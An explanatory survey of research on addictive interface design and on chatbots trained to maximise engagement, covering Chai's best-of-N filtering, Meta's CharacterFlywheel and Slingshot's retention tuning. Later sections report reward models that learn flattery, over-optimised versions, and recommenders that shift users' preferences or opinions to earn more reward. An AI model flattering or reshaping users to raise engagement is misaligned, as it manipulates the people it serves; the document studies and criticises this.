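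Most audits of dark patterns (manipulative interface designs) count those involving money or personal data, so they give little evidence of how many products try to prolong use. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) used an AI agent to audit the pages where people can request a copy of their own records from data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal information. The study checked 100 brokers by hand and ran the agent on another 356. Obstacles built into the request process were the most common problem. The agent missed some dark patterns, so its counts are probably too low.

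*When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) examined cookie banners on 14,000 popular websites. Banners with only an "accept" button had disappeared from the sample after regulators imposed large fines, but newer tricks had appeared, and their frequency varied considerably by region.

In 2024, consumer authorities in an international enforcement network examined 642 subscription websites and apps. They found at least one possible dark pattern on about 76 per cent and more than one on about 67 per cent. The results of older academic audits vary widely. Di Geronimo and colleagues reported in 2020 that 95 per cent of 240 popular mobile apps had at least one dark pattern. In 2019, Mathur and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 instances, on roughly 11 per cent of the sites. According to *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026), Mathur and colleagues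 also identified 22 outside firms that sold such designs ready-made.

The gap between 11 and 95 per cent comes largely from method. Mathur's software searched the text of shopping pages and could miss anything visual, while Di Geronimo's team used each app by hand and counted even fairly mild nudges. Platform also matters. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) reports that Gunawan and colleagues compared the apps, mobile sites and desktop sites of 105 services and often found more dark patterns on the mobile versions.

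Dark patterns can greatly increase sign-ups. In an experiment that the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz published in 2021, about 11 per cent of people accepted a dubious identity-protection plan when they had a plain choice. The figure rose to 26 per cent with mild dark patterns and 42 per cent with aggressive ones, which made refusing slow and tedious. The aggressive version made people angry but the mild one mostly did not, so companies may be able to use mild dark patterns without provoking a backlash. Less educated people were more susceptible. The experiment measured sign-ups, not how long people stayed.

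### Removing a feature or adding a pause

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes the clearest test of autoplay, a trial with 76 American Netflix users. Half, chosen at random, switched autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. The researchers then compared everyone's viewing records with those from the previous six months, when participants had watched about 50 minutes a day.

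Switching off Netflix's autoplay reduced viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened the average session by nearly 18 minutes, compared with the group that kept it on. The break between episodes grew by only about 24 seconds, so a short break often seems to be enough for people to notice that they want to stop watching. UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* quotes the researchers as saying that a five-second countdown hardly gives viewers time to reconsider.

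The reduction was relative, because daily viewing rose in both groups but rose less in the group without autoplay. The researchers think that taking part in a study about Netflix made people watch more of it. The trial was also small. Before it began, 95 per cent of participants said they felt in control of how long they watched. All of them had autoplay on, which is the default, although 62 per cent disagreed that they liked content to play automatically.

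Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, tested altered versions of TikTok on 20 people in a laboratory. When each video needed a tap to start, participants' average score on a questionnaire about feeling in control rose from 4.56 to 5.25. When a "load more" button replaced infinite scroll, the average was 4.75, a difference that could easily be chance. But participants preferred the button to the taps. One said he opened TikTok to let himself "be carried along", and that tapping for every video would spoil it. The researchers ended each session, so the experiment can't show whether people would have stopped sooner.

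A much larger effect came from putting a pause at the front door. The Danish authority recruited 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17, who were spending an average of 3 hours and 19 minutes a day on social media. After two weeks of recording their normal use, it assigned them at random to one of three groups for four weeks:

- One group had to wait six seconds whenever they opened a social media app, and then confirm that they still wanted it.
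- Another had to say how long they planned to stay, and got a reminder when the time was up.
- The remaining group answered two questions about their reasons and feelings, but only on every fifth visit.

Waiting cut daily use by 36 per cent and planning cut it by 31 per cent, while the occasional questions made little difference. In Fogg's terms, the pause made the app slightly harder to use at the moment of the prompt. The teenagers who had to wait opened apps 59 per cent less often but stayed 40 per cent longer each time, which suggests that the pause mainly removed idle checking. Every group had an intervention, so the percentages compare teenagers with their own earlier behaviour. An outside influence such as a change of season would have affected all three groups, so it can't explain why only two of them cut down.

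The teenagers were just as satisfied with social media afterwards, and felt neither lonelier nor happier. Their overnight break from social media grew by about 15 minutes, which gave them more time available for sleep.

Interrupting people who are already scrolling seems to be harder. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) followed 104 people for a week and intervened whenever someone had scrolled through short videos for more than 15 minutes. A pop-up suggesting a break got people to stop sooner than a slowly fading picture or a phone that vibrated more and more. But people who did not stop at once soon rated the pop-up poorly, while the fading picture kept its ratings longer. The pop-up worked best for impulsive people, who apparently needed a direct prompt.

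These short trials show that small changes to an interface can cause large changes in use over days or weeks, but a company's own A/B tests could run for years on millions of people.

### How much use comes from failed self-control

A person who watches less without autoplay may only have lost a convenience. Calling the extra viewing a problem requires evidence that she didn't want it, and economists have tried to measure directly whether such use is unwanted.

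In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, described in *Digital addiction* (2026). They recorded the time each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and the group's use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the others. The lasting drop is a sign of habit, because using less now makes it easier to use less later.

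Other participants got a tool for setting daily limits on their apps. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89 per cent did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which people with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated with a mathematical model that people would use the apps 31 per cent less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. This excess was under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

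The 31 per cent estimate covers unwanted use from every cause, so it can't be divided among infinite scroll, notifications and boredom. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos spread to most platforms. Participants had help setting their limits, and a tool they had to find in a settings menu would probably have had less effect. However, the estimate rises when the researchers adjust their sample to resemble the American population.

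Well-being in the paid group improved by only 0.09 standard deviations, although Allcott and colleagues note that this is 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of psychological treatments such as group training. Concentration improved most. Changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance.

People can also overuse a good product. One estimate of the cost of self-control problems is about $20 billion a year for all American social media users, while estimates of the benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

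### Wanting a platform not to exist

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) disputes an assumption behind those large benefits. Economists usually value a platform by asking how much a user would have to be paid to give it up while everybody else stays on it. Part of that amount may be compensation for being the only one left out, a harm that the platform itself creates.

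The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students the question in several ways, each involving deactivating accounts for four weeks. To make the answers count, the researchers told students they might later receive a real offer based on their answers.

| Who deactivates | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Needs $55 in payment | Needs $47 in payment |
| The student, while the researchers ask other participants on campus to do so too | Needs $39 in payment | Needs $37 in payment |
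| All participants on campus (average answer of users) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants on campus (average including non-users) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The average user wanted to be paid to quit a platform on their own, but would have paid for everyone to quit together. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Among students who used a platform but wished it did not exist, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for using it.

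Users disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the campus-wide scenario, 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. The figure for TikTok was 60 per cent, yet only 33 per cent of TikTok users said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without it. The money question and the direct question can't both be accurate measures of the same wish. Only 5 per cent of respondents wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included for comparison, so students weren't just complaining about apps in general. College students may feel more social pressure than older people do.

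People can be caught in this trap even if they have self-control. A student might use Instagram for exactly as long as she planned and still wish it didn't exist. She stays because her friends are there, so time limits and pauses would do little for her. Features that let absence damage a friendship, such as Snapchat streaks, could make it even harder to leave.

### The dispute over "addiction"

Economists and clinicians use the word "addiction" differently. Allcott and colleagues define it as habit formation combined with self-control problems, and they found both in their experiment. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual includes gambling disorder, which involves continuing to gamble despite harmful consequences, but not social media addiction.

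Questionnaires can overstate the problem. In the 2020 experiment, 84 per cent of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a component of moderate addiction, but one of these was checking the phone straight after waking up. A measure that broad mostly captures ordinary behaviour. The share with at least one sign of more severe addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down, was 41 per cent. Danish survey data suggest a similar distinction between use and addiction. Young people's well-being had no apparent link to how much they used social media, but those who scored high on an addiction scale had lower well-being. The survey can't show whether the signs of addiction or the lower well-being came first.

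European regulators have started to describe product designs as "addictive", which they can do without showing that any particular user is ill. In February 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok had breached EU law because its infinite scroll and other features could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". "Addictive design" has since appeared for the first time in the operative provisions of proposed EU laws (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

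Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to tell an addictive feature from an engaging one. People use an addictive feature in the moment but would refuse it if they could choose in advance, whereas they would gladly choose an engaging one again. Autoplay may be a choice in this sense for the TikTok user who wants to be carried along, but Maria at the bus stop may not have made any choice.

The Digital Fairness Act, one of the proposed laws, could test this. A draft would let adults switch off autoplay, streak rewards and notifications unrelated to their own activity, according to the Chinese newspaper article *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026). The number who did so would be informative only if they could find the switch. Netflix has let people turn off autoplay through the account settings on its website since 2020, but many users may not know this.

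## Chatbots trained to keep people talking

A chatbot writes each reply on the spot for one person, so a company that can measure which replies keep people talking can adjust what the chatbot writes, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts.

Staff at three companies have published detailed accounts of training chatbots to keep people talking, in products with real users. Chai Research runs a companion app, whose chatbots people use as friends or characters rather than as assistants. Meta offers AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support.

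### Chai's measure of a good reply

By 2023, Chai had millions of daily users, who talked to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, argued that a chatbot for small talk should above all be engaging and entertaining. Their main measure of this was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends in a session:

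mean conversation length = messages sent by users ÷ number of sessions

A few very long conversations can raise the mean session length a good deal. For example, sessions of 4, 6 and 20 messages have a mean of 10.

On its blog, Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric" and defines it as the share of new users who send at least one message on day thirty. A retention test takes a month, but the researchers could usually compare conversation lengths after twelve hours. They therefore used length as a proxy for retention, which was itself a proxy for enjoyment.

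To train a reward model, Chai needed examples of good and bad replies. Paying people to judge them would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers judged replies by what users did next. Suppose Tom sends a character five messages, gets five replies and closes the app. In the simplest version, a reply counts as engaging if Tom writes anything after it, so only the first four count. A stricter version requires at least two more messages, so only the first three count.

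Chai gets these labels for free and could collect about six million conversation endings a day. But the labels are crude, since Tom may have stopped because his bus came. If the fifth reply wished him good night, the scheme labels it a failure, and a model trained on enough cases like this could learn to give goodbyes a low score. This is one way the farewell tactics covered in a later section could have arisen.

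Chai then used the reward model as a filter, a method called best-of-N selection. The chatbot drafts N replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The example below shows three drafts, with invented scores, replying to Tom's message that he had a bad day at work.

| Draft reply | Predicted chance that Tom writes back |
|---|---|
| "That sounds hard. I hope tomorrow is better." | 58% |
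| "Try to get an early night." | 41% |
| "Oh no, what happened? Was it your manager again?" | 86% |

Tom gets the third reply. A good friend might well have said the same thing, so nobody could tell from this one message what the software was optimising for. The chatbot's own model does not change.

Going from four drafts to sixteen gave the filter more to choose from and lengthened conversations by about another 14 per cent. But every draft takes computing time, and people dislike waiting. When the researchers added an artificial delay of one second, conversations became 3 per cent shorter. They settled on four drafts for most of their tests.

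### Longer chats and returning users

Irvine and colleagues report that their method lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and raised thirty-day retention by more than 30 per cent, compared with the same chatbot without a filter. The detailed results cast doubt on their summary, which presents the longer conversations as the cause of the higher retention. One A/B test compared three reward models that predicted different things, including whether the user would press the button to request a different reply.

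| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in thirty-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations, yet it brought back many more users. In the test that produced the 30 per cent gain in retention, conversations grew by 16.8 per cent, far less than 70 per cent. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and considered selves, a longer visit can be a worse one, which allows for this gap between conversation length and retention.

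Part of the gain probably came from removing bad replies, which leaves users better off by most standards. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a language model that was small even in 2023, and it must have produced plenty of nonsense. When the researchers trained reward models on star ratings, avoiding one-star and two-star replies lengthened conversations by almost 10 per cent, while aiming for the top rating of four stars lengthened them by about 1 per cent, which could be chance.

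Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the model's size added 5. A company with more users can therefore build a better reward model, which is one reason chats are valuable as training data.

### Meta's loop of traffic, annotators and training

Meta's method is larger and less direct. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which users can create and share. Work began in January 2024 with Llama 3.1, one of Meta's own language models. The public launch followed in July 2024, and the last version came out in spring 2025.

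The researchers describe the product as a place for "entertainment, social connections and well-being". They define the goal of their own work more narrowly, as raising two measures of engagement. Each new version went through the same loop:

1. Meta collects conversations with the current version, filters them for privacy and safety, and draws a varied sample. No single character may supply more than 3 per cent of it.
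2. Trained annotators read a conversation and choose the more engaging of two possible replies. They also flag stock phrases and needless refusals, and rewrite poor replies.
3. Engineers train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices.
4. They train a new version of the chatbot, first on examples of good replies and then by reinforcement learning. In this stage the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely.
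5. If the new version passes its checks, a random group of users gets it for a week. Their conversations supply the next round.

The gap between the reward model's scores for two replies determines the predicted chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

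The main reward in training Meta's characters was annotators' preferences, rather than users' time or message counts. Meta also built models that predicted users' behaviour, such as whether a person would carry on within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those two predictions to help select training examples. For each sampled conversation, a model wrote several replies, and the best one entered the training set if its score was high enough. Chai's best-of-N selection is similar, but it sends the winning reply straight to a user instead of using it for training.

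Nie and colleagues found the behaviour predictions too easy to exploit, so they kept them out of reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a chatbot trained to get thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. They compare this to the trouble OpenAI had with a 2025 ChatGPT update. Users also rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer later.

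Engagement still guided the process. The annotators chose the more engaging reply, which may not be the one that would help the user most. Meta also judged its new versions and training methods by their effect on its engagement measures.

### Breadth and depth

Meta's two measures are engagement breadth (how regularly people use the product) and engagement depth (how much they do when they use it).

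breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users with any engagement

Nie and colleagues do not spell out what "total engagement" adds up, but an appendix mentions "total sends", so it is probably messages sent. Suppose four people take part in a seven-day test:

| User | Days active | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 70 |
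| Ben | 2 | 10 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 5 | 40 |

They were active on 14 of a possible 28 days, so breadth is 50 per cent. Three of them sent a total of 120 messages, so depth is 40. If a new version of the chatbot annoys Ben so much that he never opens it, breadth drops to 43 per cent but depth rises to 55, although nobody has sent any extra messages. A company judged on depth alone can therefore improve its score by driving away casual users, and a gain in depth means more when breadth has not fallen.

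Meta tested some versions on a small scale before the launch. After the launch, it served each new version to about 10 per cent of traffic for a week, while a control group of the same size kept the existing version.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.52% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.38% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
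| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% |

The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth, from different versions. Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their own figures show six, because breadth fell slightly in version 8. Five of the sixteen changes, including the fall in version 8, are too small to distinguish from no change. A one-week test can't show whether people are responding to a better chatbot or merely to a new one.

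Some of the changes behind these numbers look like ordinary improvements. Characters violated their creators' written instructions in 26.6 per cent of replies in version 2, but in only 5.8 per cent in version 8. Other changes are harder to judge. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7 per cent. In version 10 the chatbot began to send pictures unasked when it predicted that they would enrich the conversation, which the researchers call the main reason for that version's further gain.

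### How version 12 went wrong

Meta routinely computes a "win rate", the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the new version's reply higher than the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65 per cent of comparisons on users' conversations, and version 12 won 70.7 per cent. But people given version 12 engaged less deeply than those who kept the old version.

Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation. A reward model learns from a limited set of human judgements, so its scores are reliable only for replies that resemble the ones people judged. Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce whatever scores highest. After enough training, the chatbot drifts towards unusual replies that the reward model overrates, and the scores keep rising while the real quality falls.

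If annotators slightly prefer replies with some enthusiasm, a chatbot trained hard to maximize its reward model score may become enthusiastic about everything. Meta's characters overused "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", although reward models were not the only cause of such habits. In one experiment, researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's average emoji use still more than doubled during training because it copied the style of earlier messages.

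Before version 12 failed, it had won only 43.7 per cent of comparisons on conversations from Meta's internal testing, which suggests that the chatbot had adapted to one set of conversations at the expense of others. The researchers now watch for disagreement between results on internal and users' conversations, and recommend keeping the win rate below 65 per cent. However, versions 11 and 14 exceeded that limit on users' conversations, with 66.5 and 68.1 per cent, and were among the most successful. Both also won more than half of the internal comparisons, so disagreement between the two sets of results may be a better warning sign than a high win rate, though the evidence for this is limited to a single failure.

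Meta discovered the problem because its A/B test measured engagement. If a version had raised engagement and made people lonelier, the same test would have counted it as a success.

Meta's safety checks used automated classifiers to screen new characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and to block anything flagged as unsafe. A new version also had to pass automated tests and a review by people who tried to provoke bad behaviour. Such checks can stop a reply that breaks a rule, but they aren't meant to stop a pleasant conversation from going on late into the night.

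### Ash and next-day retention

A person who recovers may no longer need Ash, a problem for its makers that Chai and Meta largely avoid. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe how they tuned Ash to increase next-day (D1) retention. They edited the language model's system prompt, the written instructions it receives before each conversation, without retraining the model.

In each cycle, a team of AI agents searches recent conversations for patterns associated with users not returning. The agents write and run analysis code, test their hypotheses against the data and draft up to three new prompts. Clinical experts review every draft before it reaches users. Slingshot then tests the approved prompts against the current one for about 48 hours and adopts the best one if it beats the current prompt. The agents' part takes roughly an hour and costs about $66.

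Slingshot ran eight cycles. Multiplying the measured gains of the winning prompts gives an increase of 29.4 per cent. Zhu and colleagues consider that figure too high and estimate the real gain at 13.2 per cent.

| Cycle | Main change to the prompt | Measured gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First rewrite by the agents | 5.91% | 1.63% |
| 2 | Slower pace in first sessions | 2.45% | 1.48% |
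| 3 | None adopted | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Pacing and a ban on jargon | 1.52% | 1.10% |
| 5 | Honest over agreeable | 5.12% | 2.56% |
| 6 | A distinctive writing voice | 1.77% | 1.30% |
| 7 | More variety between replies | 3.09% | 1.91% |
| 8 | Active identity construction | 6.53% | 2.53% |

The correction addresses what statisticians call the winner's curse. If three new prompts are all exactly as good as the old one, one of them will still come out ahead by luck in a short test. A company that adopts that prompt and records its score will report progress that didn't happen, and the errors compound if it does this every cycle.

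Zhu and colleagues therefore pulled each winning result towards the average gain of all nineteen prompts they had tested, which was 1.02 per cent:

corrected gain = 1.02 + b × (measured gain − 1.02)

b = t² / (t² + s²)

Here s is the test's standard error, a measure of how far luck could have moved the result, and t is the estimated spread of the prompts' true effects, 1.88 percentage points. A noisier test gives a smaller b. Cycle 1 had a standard error of 5 points, so its b was only 0.12 and the correction removed most of its measured gain. Cycle 5 had a smaller measured gain, but its test was more precise, so its b was 0.37 and its corrected gain was larger than Cycle 1's.

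The 13.2 per cent has a 95 per cent range of 4.4 to 22.7, and a second method of correction gives 11.1. These are all relative increases, so if 30 in 100 people used to come back the next day, an increase of 13.2 per cent means that about 34 now do. Luck has probably inflated Meta's best results a little too, because they are the largest of several noisy measurements, but Meta's tests were more precise than Slingshot's.

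### The limits on Ash's objective

In every cycle, software checked the chatbot's messages for safety violations, such as mishandling a suicidal user or offering an unrequested diagnosis, and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A prompt that did worse on either measure was rejected, even if it improved retention.

In cycle 4, a prompt that told Ash to be brief had an acceptable retention result, but 13.78 per cent of its messages were sycophantic, against 2.72 per cent for the prompt then in use. Slingshot rejected the new prompt. The sycophancy was unintended, and retention alone gave no reason for the rejection. Among the prompts that Slingshot adopted, sycophancy stayed between about 1.6 and 2.7 per cent, and safety violations never exceeded 0.04 per cent of messages.

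After eight rounds of tuning for return visits, the instructions tell Ash to let the user decide how emotional a conversation becomes. If someone complains that the dog keeps wetting the floor, Ash should talk about the dog, not hidden feelings of losing control. If someone wants "just a check-in", Ash should not add another probing question. Zhu and colleagues chose which excerpts to publish, but these show that tuning for retention can make a chatbot more restrained, perhaps partly because people return to one that leaves them alone when they ask.

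### Does coming back mean getting better?

Zhu and colleagues call retention a "convenient proxy" and say they ultimately care about outcomes such as fewer symptoms. They give three reasons for not optimising those outcomes directly. First, clinical questionnaires burden users, and the people who fill them in are not typical. Second, heavier use of Ash is associated with greater improvement in depression. Third, a chatbot has to get people to come back before anyone can measure its long-term effects.

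In *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026) had before-and-after scores on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, from just 298 people. Scores from those who do answer can also overstate improvement. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) cite research on another app in which people whose depression did not improve stopped completing the PHQ-9 sooner.

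But Slingshot has worked on a way around this. Tieleman and colleagues trained a language model to estimate a person's PHQ-9 score from a week of conversations with Ash. On 422 people it had not seen, its estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average error was 4 points on a scale of 0 to 27. That is too imprecise for tracking one person, because doctors generally treat a change of 5 points as meaningful, and the researchers say they still need to validate the model on changes within the same person. But random errors partly cancel out across thousands of users, so such estimates might eventually help compare two versions of Ash.

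The estimated scores would work better as a check than as a target. If Slingshot tuned Ash to lower them, the chatbot might learn to steer people away from mentioning their symptoms, which would improve the scores without making anyone better. Meta's version 12 failed in much the same way. Depression also changes too slowly for a 48-hour test.

Wolfe and colleagues found that estimated depression scores improved by 0.54 standard deviations among the heaviest users of Ash and by 0.13 among people who dropped out early. Nobody assigned these people to use Ash more or less, so this link is not enough to establish that more use caused the improvement. Ash may have helped those who stayed, or people who were already recovering may have had more energy to keep going. Wolfe and colleagues caution against using the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement.

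A later study of 1,284 new users found only a faint connection between how much they used a chatbot and how they were doing four weeks later. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, asked people at the start and again after four weeks about their sleep, relationships, satisfaction with life and days spent out of the house. All four improved slightly, by 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations, but the study had no control group, so the change could be natural recovery. After the researchers allowed for people's first answers, active days, sessions and minutes each accounted for about 1 per cent of the differences in their later answers. The number of messages people sent did not predict any of the four outcomes.

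That last finding weakens the case for treating conversation length as a sign of benefit, although Ash's users may differ from people who chat with fictional characters. It gives Slingshot's choice some support, since regular use was at least slightly linked with feeling better. But the study covers only people who were still answering questions after four weeks. A retention measure counts everyone who leaves as a loss, yet Van Swearingen and colleagues point out that some of the others may have left because they felt good and no longer needed support.

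Other research on Ash has similar limits. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) found that the link between engagement and symptoms depended on whether people were improving, so heavy use can be a good sign in one person and a bad one in another. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) reports better health among active users than among people who signed up but stayed inactive, and warns against reading this as cause and effect. Slingshot staff wrote or co-wrote much of the research on Ash.

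The argument that people must come back first is the most convincing of the three. In Wolfe's sample 52 per cent of users dropped out early, and a chatbot can do little for someone who opens it only once. Next-day return is also a fairly mild target, because a second visit is far short of dependence. The argument weakens as retention rises, and it doesn't justify indefinitely delaying the measurement of symptoms.

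To know which prompt reduces depression more, Slingshot would need to run one longer trial of the original prompt against the latest and compare depression scores at the end. Zhu and colleagues write that company policy forbids leaving users on a prompt they strongly believe is worse. But their main evidence that the old prompt is worse is that fewer people came back the next day.

### What the companies did not measure

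All three companies wrote down what they were optimising, which outsiders usually have to infer. Their randomised tests are also good evidence that such methods change people's behaviour. Users wrote more or returned more often because of changes the companies made for that purpose.

The published tests do not show whether the extra use was good for anyone. Chai asked for star ratings and Meta counted thumbs-ups, but these are opinions about single replies. None of the published A/B results cover whether people slept less, saw their friends more or less often, or later wished they had stopped sooner.

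Finding out would not have been especially hard, because the companies had already divided users into random groups. They could have sent a short questionnaire to a sample of each group some weeks later. Or they could have offered both groups a tool for limiting their use, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media, and seen which group wanted it more.

It is less clear how far other companies work this way. Nie and colleagues describe the methods of two of the best-known companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, as "opaque". They contrast these apps with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose main aim they take to be accurate and helpful answers. OpenAI has explained its 2025 ChatGPT update, but that explanation covers one episode, not everything the company measures and rewards. The methods of Chai, Meta and Slingshot show what is possible with a chatbot, but they don't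 establish what any other company has done.

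## Training on approval, flattery and influence over the user

Software that is rewarded according to people's reactions can increase its reward by serving people better or by changing them so that they react better to what it already offers. Chai's and Meta's engagement figures would rise in either case.

### A two-step example

Engineers often model a system that makes a series of choices as a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states (the situations the system can be in), a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward at each step. Training looks for the way of choosing actions that collects the most reward over a number of steps, called the horizon. Most such models treat the user's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the preferences change too, so an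 action can alter what the user wants.

Suppose a video app picks two clips for Leo, one after the other, and its reward is the number of minutes he watches. Leo likes cookery and is lukewarm about celebrity feuds. Watching a single feud clip would make him interested in feuds and bored with cookery.

| Leo's taste at the time | Minutes watched of a cookery clip | Minutes watched of a feud clip |
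|---|---|---|
| Prefers cookery | 6 | 3 |
| Prefers feuds | 2 | 12 |

The app's total reward is:

total = R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two clips, θ₁ is Leo's taste at the start, θ₂ is his taste after the first clip, and R is the number of minutes in the table. The problem is that θ₂ depends on a₁.

An app that plans only one step ahead shows cookery both times and gets 6 + 6 = 12 minutes. An app that plans both steps shows a feud clip first, losing three minutes on that clip but getting 3 + 12 = 15 in total. No one programmed it to change Leo's taste, and it doesn't need a concept of taste to choose the sequence with the higher total.

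Better cookery clips would also raise the total. If the app could find some that Leo watched for 8 minutes each, two of them would total 16 minutes, and changing his taste would no longer bring any gain. The incentive to change people therefore depends partly on how hard it is to please them as they are.

### Whose preferences should count

Whether the feud plan is bad for Leo depends on whether we judge it by his original taste or his new one. Two feud clips are worth 3 + 3 = 6 by his original taste, compared with 12 for cookery, but 24 by his new taste, compared with 4 for cookery. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous", because no plan is best by every set of preferences the person might end up with. In their own example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points on the first exposure because Bob hates it, but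 gains 100 on each later one because he has come to like it, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead will convert him.

Judging everything by the preferences people started with overlooks that they go to teachers and therapists partly to change. Carroll and colleagues object to this standard with the example of Charlie, who comes to a therapy chatbot believing in his own unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences would encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to doubt them.

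Shortening the horizon creates a different problem, even though the one-step app left Leo's taste alone. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will use too much of it. Only a system with a longer horizon can take the lost trust into account.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either rewards some kinds of unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. One of their own proposals allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no system at all. Under this rule, the system would do nothing in Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

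### What happened to simulated users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning to predict better or by making its audience more predictable, for instance by driving away the people whose clicks are hardest to guess. Ordinary training often doesn't produce the second strategy because it optimizes only for immediate results.

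The researchers then added an outer loop, which ran several recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. This loop compared results over a longer period, so it could favour recommenders that had changed their users. In a simulated news feed, users' interests drifted sooner, faster and further with the loop than without it. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed did best over a month is running a similar loop by hand. In principle, its software could come to change users even if each model is optimised only for the next click.

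Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, coined the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. They simulated a recommender that offered 30 political articles to each of five users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on anything else. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, which raised their chance of clicking on articles from their own side.

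The recommender learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, before switching to left-wing ones, which now drew extra clicks. It did much the same in reverse to right-wing users, but not to the centrist.

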